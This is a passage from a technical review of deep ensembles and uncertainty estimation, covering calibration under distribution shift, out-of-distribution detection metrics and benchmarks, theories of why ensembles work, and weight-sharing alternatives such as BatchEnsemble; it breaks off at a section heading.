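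Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but fell behind other methods on shifted ones, because the right temperature depends on the data. Suppose a network with two labels is 97% confident and 90% accurate on clean images. A temperature of 1.58 lowers its confidence to 90%. If the network is 90% confident but only 60% accurate on blurred images, the same temperature lowers its confidence to 80%, which is still 20 points too high. The blurred images need a temperature of 5.4, which can't be worked out from the clean images.

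The ensembles also did best on text. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested them on posts from ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the other topics. The last-layer methods made more confident errors than the ordinary network.

The methods' results were closer when predicting clicks on online ads in a dataset of 37 million examples. Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. The ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% of the values were random, after which MC dropout overtook it. The ensemble's median ECE was no better than the ordinary network's (10.0 points against 9.7). Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

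Success on MNIST is poor evidence that a method will work elsewhere. The Bayesian network was the least accurate method on ordinary MNIST digits but had by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. Yet it fell behind the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and did worst on the advertising data, and the team found it hard to get working at all on ImageNet.

Ensembles kept improving with size up to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain. In a harder test, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA were also given DNA from 60 unknown classes. The ensemble did best again, yet fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

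### A shift in season and climate

For *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues collected data with natural shifts, rather than artificial ones such as blur and random categories. The data include ten million weather records from the Russian company Yandex. They trained models on records from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and tested them on records from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. They used ensembles of ten gradient-boosted decision tree models, so the results are evidence about averaging rather than about neural networks.

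| Test data | Temperature error, one model | Temperature error, ensemble | Rain and snow accuracy, one model | Rain and snow accuracy, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar climates and season | 1.60 °C | 1.52 °C | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Shifted | 2.60 °C | 2.37 °C | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Averaging helped on both kinds of data, but accuracy fell by about 22 points with or without it.

The ensemble was much better than a single model at showing which temperature forecasts to distrust. Malinin and colleagues replaced the forecasts with the true values one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the squared error remaining after each replacement. On familiar and shifted data together, this average was 2.32 for a single model and 1.34 for the ensemble, a reduction of 42%. The forecasts' own squared error fell by only about 14%, so most of the improvement came from better uncertainty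 estimates. The corresponding reduction for rain and snow was only 9%.

### Grading a detector of unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Suppose it ranks ten images from most to least suspicious as U N U U N U N N N N, where U is an unfamiliar image and N a normal one. Three measures are common:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of pairs of one U and one N in which the U ranks higher. Here it is 20 of 24 pairs, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.
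- The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal images that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only four unfamiliar images, the detector has to catch them all. The top six images then raise an alarm, including two of the six normal ones, so the rate is 33%.
- AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how many of the alarms are correct. One can estimate it by computing this share at each U in the ranking and averaging. The shares are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, which gives 0.77.

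If there were twice as many normal images with the same scores, AUROC and the false-positive rate would not change, but AUPR would fall to 0.65. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, reported both AUROC and AUPR for this reason. A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare.

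Papers differ in which images they count as "positive". *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark, uses the normal ones. The threshold then has to accept 95% of the normal images, and the false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector also accepts. In the example, this rate is 75% instead of 33%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) switched to counting unfamiliar images as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

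### The top-probability baseline

The simplest way to flag an unfamiliar input is to check whether the network's highest softmax probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this method on images, text and speech, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". When the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 0.95 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

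The probabilities themselves were misleading. An MNIST network was 91% confident on average when shown random noise. Its confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even more confident about the digits. Temperature scaling makes the probabilities more realistic but hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.881 on the unfamiliar images most similar to CIFAR-10.

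Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect the more closely they resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper articles. The AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar text was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

OpenOOD therefore has separate tests for near and far unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues define near inputs as having new labels but a similar style, while far inputs also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and the far sets include images of digits, textures and scenes. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet, they grouped the unfamiliar sets by how difficult they were to detect, so part of the gap between near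 and far results on ImageNet comes from the grouping itself.

Zhang and colleagues also test full-spectrum detection, which counts some shifted images as normal. For example, a detector should not reject a blurry photo of a dog as an unknown object, because it still shows a dog. This was a significant challenge for every method they tested, since damage to an image can raise the score used to flag unknown objects, just as a new kind of object can.

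### Measuring distance inside the network

The layer before the raw scores turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. A detector can measure how far these are from the features of the training images. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the average feature list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary within classes. An image with features $h$ gets the score

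$$\min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. For example, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but 16 where it is 0.5.

This works well if each class's features form a bell-shaped cloud and the clouds have similar shapes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that real features may not fit this pattern, which can make the score unreliable. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption by using the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, but it requires storing features from the training set.

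The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5. ASH is a method that removes most of the smaller feature values before computing the raw scores.

| Suspicion score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
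| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method was best everywhere. ASH was the best of these four on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours beat the top probability on CIFAR-10 but not on the near images for ImageNet, where the Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance.

### Ensembles against feature distances

The main OpenOOD v1.5 results do not include deep ensembles, but *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested them on the original OpenOOD. Their AUROC on the near images was 0.911 for CIFAR-10 and 0.826 for CIFAR-100. Both versions use the same near datasets, so the results can be roughly compared. In v1.5, a single network's top probability scored 0.880 and 0.803, so an ensemble seems to add two or three points. On CIFAR-10, that puts it about level with nearest neighbours (0.906), a method that needs only one network.

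*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared an ensemble of five networks with several single-network methods, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The table gives their AUROCs. GOEN, Ray's own method, feeds the entropy, a Mahalanobis distance and a measure of similarity to the known classes into a small extra network.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 (50 classes) | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
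| Low top probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| GOEN | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Nearest neighbours had a higher average than the ensemble only because of the random noise. The ensemble was better on both sets of real images, which matter more in practice.

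The feature-based scores were also at a disadvantage because they used an ordinary network that was only 87.1% accurate. The same design reached 95.1% in OpenOOD, and the ensemble here reached 95.3%. The low Mahalanobis results may therefore be due more to that network than to the method. GOEN had an advantage because Ray trained its extra network on 5,000 SVHN images and random noise. The test used different SVHN images, but house numbers were no longer unfamiliar. A version trained with noise alone still scored 0.922 on SVHN, so the SVHN training explains only a small part of GOEN's lead.

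Feature distances did worse on brain signals. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested networks that recognise imagined movements. MC dropout was the best detector on two datasets, with median AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.74, and a deep ensemble was best on a third, with 0.69. Nearest neighbours, which relies on feature distances, was worse than both by a statistically significant margin. None of these detectors would be reliable enough to use alone.

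Users can also combine ensembles with other scores for detecting unfamiliar data. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks of one design on ImageNet. Their accuracies were all between 74.2% and 74.5%, but they differed widely in how well they detected unfamiliar images. With RankFeat, a feature-based method, and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the best network wrongly accepted 47% of unfamiliar plant photographs and the worst accepted 85%. Published comparisons that use a single network can therefore depend heavily on chance.

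Fang and colleagues then averaged the features or raw scores of several networks before computing the suspicion score. With four networks, the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted by RankFeat fell from an average of 63% to 41%. The share accepted using the top probability fell only from 58% to 53%. They suggest that averaging helps features more because features contain more information than raw scores and differ more between networks.

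### Entropy or disagreement?

Disagreement among ensemble members is not always the best sign that an input is unfamiliar. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, with ImageNet as the familiar data. On some unfamiliar datasets, its false-positive rate was 30–40% worse than that of a single network's entropy. They argue that ensembles help because each member is an imperfect detector and averaging several detectors reduces their errors. Averaging a score designed for detection, such as the energy, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, worked better still. The energy uses the overall size of the raw scores $z_k$, which the softmax discards.

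*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also found that the ensemble detected near inputs better than a single network because it was more confident on normal images, not because its members disagreed. Its confidence on near inputs was about the same as the single network's, so the gap in confidence between normal images and near inputs was wider.

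On the weather data, however, disagreement was clearly the better sign of a shift. For rain and snow, mutual information distinguished shifted from familiar records with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.66 for low confidence. Rain is hard to predict even in a familiar climate, so low confidence is probably too common there to indicate that the climate is new. Low confidence was slightly better for finding wrong predictions.

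Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, found a much larger difference in a simulation without trained networks. In the simulation, people could check only the 10% of predictions with the highest suspicion scores. Ranking by disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking by entropy in all 40 settings. One reason is that a prediction near 50/50 is often wrong even when all the members agree on it. It therefore makes sense to start with entropy when choosing which predictions to check, and to use disagreement to look for a change in the data.

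### When every member is confidently wrong

An ensemble can't detect an unfamiliar input if all its members make the same confident mistake. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why this happens. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own labels apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

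Training more networks does not add the missing information, because they all learn from the same images and labels. If each of five members is 99% sure that a dog is a cat, the ensemble is also 99% sure, and the members don't disagree at all. Members disagree only when their different random starts lead them to different answers.

The shape of the function each network computes can also make ensemble members confident together. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so each network is a patchwork of linear functions. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that such networks extend their confidence into regions without training data, so common uncertainty measures can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two members have raw scores of $2t$ and $3t$ for "yes" at a distance $t$ from the training data.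 At $t = 1$ their probabilities are 88% and 95%. At $t = 5$ their raw scores are five times as far apart, but both probabilities exceed 99.99%. The ensemble's probabilities would reveal the unfamiliar input only if the members' scores had opposite signs.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the features of ImageNet networks contain enough information to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both, an advantage no real detector has, and it still confused the two on the harder datasets. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. They conclude that neither ensembles nor larger models and datasets fix the underlying problem. Detection therefore can't be guaranteed to work,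 but it can still be useful, since AUROCs on CIFAR-10 are around 0.9.

Adding unfamiliar images to the training data supplies some of the information it otherwise lacks. In outlier exposure, a network learns to assign equal probability to every label when shown such images. In OpenOOD v1.5, this raised the AUROC on near images from 0.803 to 0.883 for CIFAR-100. The extra training images and half of the near datasets came from ImageNet, although their classes did not overlap. Outlier exposure lowered the AUROC on far images from 0.901 to 0.890 for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

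## Why do ensembles help, and would one larger network do as well?

Averaging identical networks changes nothing, so an ensemble can help only if its members differ. Random starting weights produce large differences without extra effort, and most explanations of why ensembles work begin with those differences. But a single larger network is often as accurate as an ensemble of small ones. In most direct tests, a single network that matched the ensemble on familiar data also matched it on shifted data.

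### Different starts lead to different functions

The training loss is like the height of a landscape with one dimension for every weight, and training is like walking downhill from a random starting point. The landscape has many valleys whose floors are about equally low. Fort and colleagues proposed that networks trained from different starting points end up in different valleys and compute different functions, while the common Bayesian approximations explore only one valley.

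Different weights do not guarantee different functions. Listing the units of a layer in another order changes the weights but not the output. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions, and measured disagreement as the share of $N$ test images to which two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ give different labels:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f_1(x_n) \neq f_2(x_n)\right].$$

They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, which reached accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Copies of a network saved at different points in one training run had similar weights and predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, and their predictions differed by about the same amount for every pair. The starting weights contributed more to this disagreement than the order of the training images.

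A straight line between the weights of two trained networks passes through a region of high loss, but earlier researchers had found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues followed one of these paths and saw the accuracy stay fairly constant while the predictions changed. Similarly accurate networks can therefore compute different functions even when a low-loss path connects them.

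### Sampling around one solution

Fort and colleagues then tested whether one trained network could supply enough variety. They generated new networks around it in four ways:

- Random directions: move the weights some distance in a random direction.
- Dropout: switch off random units.
- Diagonal Gaussian: fit a separate bell curve to the recent values of each weight during training, and draw new weights from these curves.
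- Low-rank Gaussian: do the same for the few main directions in which the weights varied together.

They plotted each new network's accuracy against its disagreement with the original. A poor network disagrees with others simply by being wrong, so they divided the disagreement by the new network's error rate. For comparison, they calculated how much two networks with accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ would disagree over $C$ labels if their errors were independent:

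$$d = a(1-a^*) + a^*(1-a) + (1-a)(1-a^*)\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

Two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten labels would disagree on 18.9% of images, 1.89 times their error rate, if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels. At the other extreme, a network that copies another's predictions and randomly changes some of the labels can disagree with it only by losing accuracy.

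Independently trained networks fell between these limits and combined accuracy with disagreement better than any of the four sampling methods. Their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks. On the unfamiliar SVHN images, the divergence among five predictions was 0.384 for independent networks, compared with 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the diagonal Gaussian. Sampling around every member of an ensemble improved it further, but by less than training from several starts did.

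This explanation depends on the networks starting from different random weights. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same valley of the loss surface, so they disagree too little for combining them to give a worthwhile improvement. Much current training begins from a pretrained model, so an ensemble made by rerunning only the fine-tuning may bring little benefit.

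### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible after training. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles approximate this average by covering several of the posterior's peaks. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) set out the assumptions behind this view. It interprets weight decay as a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so each trained network sits at a local peak of the posterior. The ensemble then replaces the whole posterior with $M$ equal spikes at such peaks. A single bell curve around one peak would include nearby weights that a spike leaves out, but it would miss the other peaks.

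The main objection to treating an ensemble as an approximation to the posterior is that training finds peaks of the posterior rather than drawing samples from it. Suppose the region around one peak holds 90% of the posterior probability and the region around another holds 10%. If random starts lead to each equally often, the ensemble will give them equal weight. Each network is also a single point in its region, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty within each region.

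Hoffmann and Elster widen each spike by fitting a Gaussian around each member's last-layer weights after ordinary training. This adds a term to the epistemic variance but barely changes the average prediction. Wilson and Izmailov's method, MultiSWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that each member passed through during training. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) examines the same idea, using Bayesian approximations that can be added to members after training.

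Anchored ensembles instead change the training by adding a penalty that pulls each member's weights toward its own random draw from the prior, whereas ordinary weight decay would pull them all toward zero. The members' weights should then stay different wherever the data do little to move them. Repulsive ensembles, which D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed in 2021, push the members away from each other during training.

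Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, put these methods into one framework. They look for a distribution $Q$ over weights that minimizes

$$\int \ell(\theta)\, dQ(\theta) + \lambda\, D(Q, P),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ a reference distribution and $D$ a penalty for departing from it. If $\ell$ is the log loss over the training set, $D$ the KL divergence and $\lambda = 1$, the best $Q$ is the Bayesian posterior with $P$ as its prior. A plain ensemble has no penalty, and then the problem has no unique answer. If two settings of the weights share the lowest loss, a 50/50 mixture of them is exactly as good as a 99/1 mixture, so nothing determines how much weight each deserves.

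A strictly convex penalty ensures that only one distribution is best. Wild and colleagues use one that also makes the ensemble members repel each other, and prove that the ensemble converges to this best distribution as the number of members and the training time go to infinity. The proof does not show that an ensemble with only a few members will give better probabilities.

In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) reply with a defense of the plain ensemble that lets the training data choose the prior, a practice known as empirical Bayes. They prove that if every conceivable prior is allowed, the ones that make the training data most probable put all their probability on the best-fitting weights. These weights all explain the data equally well, so Bayes' rule multiplies their prior probabilities by the same number, and the posterior equals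 the prior. Averaging several perfectly trained networks is therefore exact Bayesian averaging under such a prior.

The theorem justifies less than the title suggests. A prior with all its probability on one best-fitting network also satisfies it, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer five networks to one. It also requires every ensemble member to reach the highest possible likelihood.

### Equal uncertainty, equal disagreement

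The usual argument for ensembles is that their members disagree more on shifted data, where the training examples constrain them less. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether this disagreement adds something that a single network lacks.

Abe and colleagues used the Brier version of uncertainty, in which an ensemble's total is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance among their predictions. The variance was higher on shifted images, but each member was also less certain about those images, and the predictions of uncertain networks can differ more. They therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If the usual argument is right, the variance should still be higher on the shifted images.

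It was almost the same. They tested ten five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted images came from damaged test sets, from new test sets collected in the same way as the originals (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2), and from CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's labels but takes images from ImageNet. In most cases the difference was a few percent or not statistically significant. The exceptions, such as one DenseNet ensemble under the strongest random noise, followed no consistent pattern across networks and datasets.

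An exact Bayesian method can pass this test. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose posterior one can calculate exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0 than on the training interval, even at inputs with the same noise. They conclude that one should not treat the members of a deep ensemble as true samples from a posterior, and they advise caution in using the variance among members to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

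All the shifted images in this test had one of the known labels, so the test gives little evidence about objects from unknown classes. Abe and colleagues also limit their conclusions to neural networks. Disagreement between ensemble members did clearly reveal a change of climate in weather forecasts, but those ensembles were made of decision trees.

### Familiar performance predicts shifted performance

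Ensembles are more accurate than their members on familiar data as well as on shifted data. Earlier researchers found that a network's accuracy on a shifted test set can often be predicted from its accuracy on the original one, because many different networks lie close to a line when the two accuracies are plotted against each other. A method has "effective robustness" if its accuracy on the shifted set is higher than expected from this line.

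Abe and colleagues plotted ensembles and single networks together, using 137 already trained networks for CIFAR-10, 78 for ImageNet, and others they trained themselves. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, one straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in error across 367 single networks and ensembles. For CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, the figure was 85%. Ensembles also showed no advantage on log loss or the Brier score, and neither mixing network designs nor using MC dropout put a model above the line.

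The pattern was less clear for calibration. A network's expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones, so there was no trend against which to compare ensembles. Ensembles did have some advantage in ECE over single networks on CIFAR-10.1. A version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them was more predictable on CIFAR-10, and by that measure ensembles were no better than single networks with similar calibration on familiar data.

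An ensemble still improves on its members under shift. But the result means that a single network that performs as well as the ensemble on familiar data should also do about as well under shift, so one can't assume that the ensemble is more robust than a comparable single network.

### The same images improve

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Two models with the same average score could still succeed on different images, so the researchers also calculated how much each model improved on a single ResNet-18 for each image. The ensemble and the wider network tended to improve most on the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

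Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because both improvements are measured against the same small network. When that network gets an image badly wrong, both improvements tend to be larger. Even if the three models' scores were independent and had equal variance across images, the correlation would be 0.5.

Abe and colleagues addressed the problem by running controls in which they replaced either the ensemble with a second single network or the wide network with a second ensemble, choosing replacements with similar performance. The pattern of improvements did not differ significantly, so an ensemble and a wide network are about as similar as two ensembles.

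Averaging improves the Brier score by the variance among the members, so Abe and colleagues infer that disagreement among the members estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction. In the controls, better models of any kind tend to improve predictions on the same images, which are probably the hard ones, so the controls support this inference only in part.

### The wider network that did not help

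An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether their ensemble of ten did better under shift simply because it had more weights. On CIFAR-10, they trained ordinary and dropout networks with twice as many filters, the small pattern detectors in a convolutional layer. These wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals on moderately and strongly damaged images.

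Doubling the filters may not have enlarged the network enough. It roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer also receives twice as many inputs, but an ensemble of ten has ten times as many as the original network. The comparisons also differ, because Abe and colleagues picked a single network that already matched the ensemble on familiar images, while Ovadia and colleagues fixed the width in advance. If doubling the filters hardly improved the 20-layer network on clean images, the line would predict little improvement on damaged ones.

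The calibration results are easier to reconcile, because averaging members' predictions lowers confidence, whereas widening a network does not necessarily do so. Since expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data hardly predicts ECE on shifted data, a wide network could match an ensemble's accuracy and still be worse calibrated.

The kind of shift may matter too. Abe and colleagues focused mainly on natural shifts. They found that single networks could depart from the line under severe artificial damage, though their results still overlapped with those of ensembles. An experiment that would settle this is to widen a single network until it matches the ensemble of ten on clean images, then compare the two on the same damaged images, before and after temperature scaling. Without that experiment, the 2019 control shows that a modest increase in width is no substitute for an ensemble, but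 a larger increase might be.

### Forcing the members to disagree

An ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus their disagreement. Training the networks to disagree more therefore helps only if it raises their average loss by less than it raises their disagreement.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalized disagreement between members, measured in four ways. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks such as ResNet-8. For large networks such as ResNet-18, it made 61% of the ensembles worse and did not significantly change another 29%.

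Penalizing disagreement hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks was 71.5% accurate with ordinary training, 71.4% with a mild penalty for disagreement, and 70.2% with a strong reward for it.

The reason is that large classifiers are right and confident about most images. Suppose four members each give the correct label a probability of 0.99, giving the ensemble a log loss of 0.01. They can't disagree more without at least one of them becoming less accurate or less confident. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.11. A reward for disagreement would help if it acted only on mistakes, but during training we can't know which predictions on new images will be wrong. The reward increased disagreement mostly on test images that an ordinary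 ensemble already labelled correctly.

Numerical predictions have no such limit. One member can guess too high and another too low, so their errors cancel. Large networks that predict numbers could benefit from a reward for disagreement, which supports this explanation.

Variety that does not weaken an ensemble's members helps only a little. Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from already trained networks. Among ensembles with equally good members, those that mixed different designs did slightly better than those with a single design. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though these made very similar predictions. Someone with several trained classifiers should therefore choose members by their individual scores before considering variety.

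### What theory predicts for very wide networks

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a model simple enough to analyse. It is a network with one hidden layer of $D$ units, or features, whose incoming weights $\omega_i$ are random and never trained. Training adjusts only the output weights $\theta_i$:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\, \phi(\omega_i, x).$$

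The loss is squared error on $N$ training examples. If $D$ is greater than $N$, many choices of output weights fit every example exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest ones. The next step is to compare two ways of removing the randomness.

Making one network wider averages out the randomness in its features. As $D$ grows, the prediction approaches a fixed function,

$$h_\infty(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y,$$

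where $y$ lists the training answers, $K$ holds the average product of the features for every pair of training inputs, and $k(x)$ holds the same averages between $x$ and each training input.

The alternative is to keep $D$ fixed and average infinitely many networks, each with its own random features. Their average prediction is $h_\infty(x)$ plus a correction that depends on how the features at $x$ vary together with those at the training inputs. If the correction is zero, an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide network make the same predictions.

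The correction is zero when the features behave like independent Gaussian variables, as earlier theory had assumed. Dern and colleagues state that it is also zero under much weaker conditions, but a small example shows that this can't hold exactly in general. The example has one training input, whose answer is 1. Each feature equals 1 or 2 at the training input, with equal probability, and always equals 1 at a new input. An infinitely wide network predicts 0.6 at the new input. Networks with two features predict 1, 0.6 or 0.5, depending on the feature values drawn, and their average prediction is 0.675. With ten features, the average is 0.611. The difference shrinks as the networks get wider, so the equivalence holds approximately for wide networks.

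The comparison also works when the total number of features is fixed at $MD$, either in one network or split among $M$ networks with $D$ features each. Both options have about the same expected prediction. If one network with $D$ features has variance $V$ across random draws, averaging $M$ of them reduces the variance to $V/M$. A single network's variance is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features, so the network with $MD$ features also has a variance of about $V/M$. The two options should therefore make similar errors on any test data.

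Dern and colleagues saw this equivalence in experiments with random features and with ordinary trained networks on California house prices. It did not hold when networks had fewer features than training examples. Averaging then works like a penalty on large weights, which may be why older results on ensembles of small models do not carry over to larger ones. With a small explicit penalty on the weights of wide networks, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide network grows at most in proportion to the penalty. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024), a concurrent analysis that tunes the penalty optimally, also finds that ensembles have little advantage over a larger single model.

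The theory gives the members' variance an unusual meaning. If their average is the infinitely wide network, the variance measures how far a network of finite width typically is from it. In other words, it measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, which matches the suggestion of Abe and colleagues from 2022. For Gaussian features the variance is

$$\frac{r^2(x)\, \lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1},$$

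where $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and the norm measures how complex the fitted function is. The variance then does rank inputs from most to least certain as a Bayesian method would. But its size depends on the width of the networks. With six training examples, going from 200 features to 400 halves the variance, although nobody has learned anything new about the data. For other features even the ranking can differ, and in tests with ReLU units the two kinds of variance differed substantially.

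This model holds the training data fixed, so its variance excludes how much predictions would change with a different training set, an effect Jain and Bates measured in real ensembles. The model also omits feature learning, through which real networks with different starting weights could come to rely on different patterns in an image. It therefore explains why averaging networks and widening one network can be interchangeable, but it can't show that they always are for trained classifiers.

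In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still attributed the strongest uncertainty estimates to differences between modes. This fits the comparison by Fort and colleagues, but every method there started from the same size of network, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger network would have done as well. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They advise choosing between the two on practical grounds, such as the computation available for training and prediction.

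## Can one network give ensemble-quality uncertainty?

A phone or a car may not have enough memory and compute to store and run five networks, so researchers have looked for ways to get an ensemble's uncertainty estimates with close to the resources of one network. Some methods keep several members that share weights or come from a single training run. Others use a single network and estimate directly how unfamiliar an input is.

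### Members that share a weight matrix

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all the members one shared weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and gave each member $m$ two short lists of numbers, $r_m$ and $s_m$. The member's own matrix is a rescaled copy of the shared one:

$$W_m = W \circ r_m s_m^\top,$$

where the circle means multiplying entry by entry. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W$ has 1,000,000 weights and each member adds 2,000. Four members therefore need 1,008,000 weights, against 4,000,000 for four separate layers. Narrow layers save less, and a four-member version of the image network ResNet-32 had 10% more weights than a single network.

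BatchEnsemble reliably saves memory, but it may not save time. A computer can process all the members in one batch, without building the rescaled matrices, by multiplying a layer's inputs by $r_m$, applying $W$, and multiplying the outputs by $s_m$. But it still has to apply $W$ once for every member. Wen and colleagues reported that four members ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble, a speedup that requires hardware with idle capacity. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, saw no such gain on one of Google's TPU chips. BatchEnsemble took 2.55 milliseconds per image there, compared with 2.54 for four separate networks and 0.63 for one.

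In the original tests on CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble was 80.3% accurate, compared with 78.3% for a single network and 81.0% for an ordinary ensemble. It trained for 50% longer than the single network because each member received only part of every batch.

### Does BatchEnsemble behave like an ensemble?

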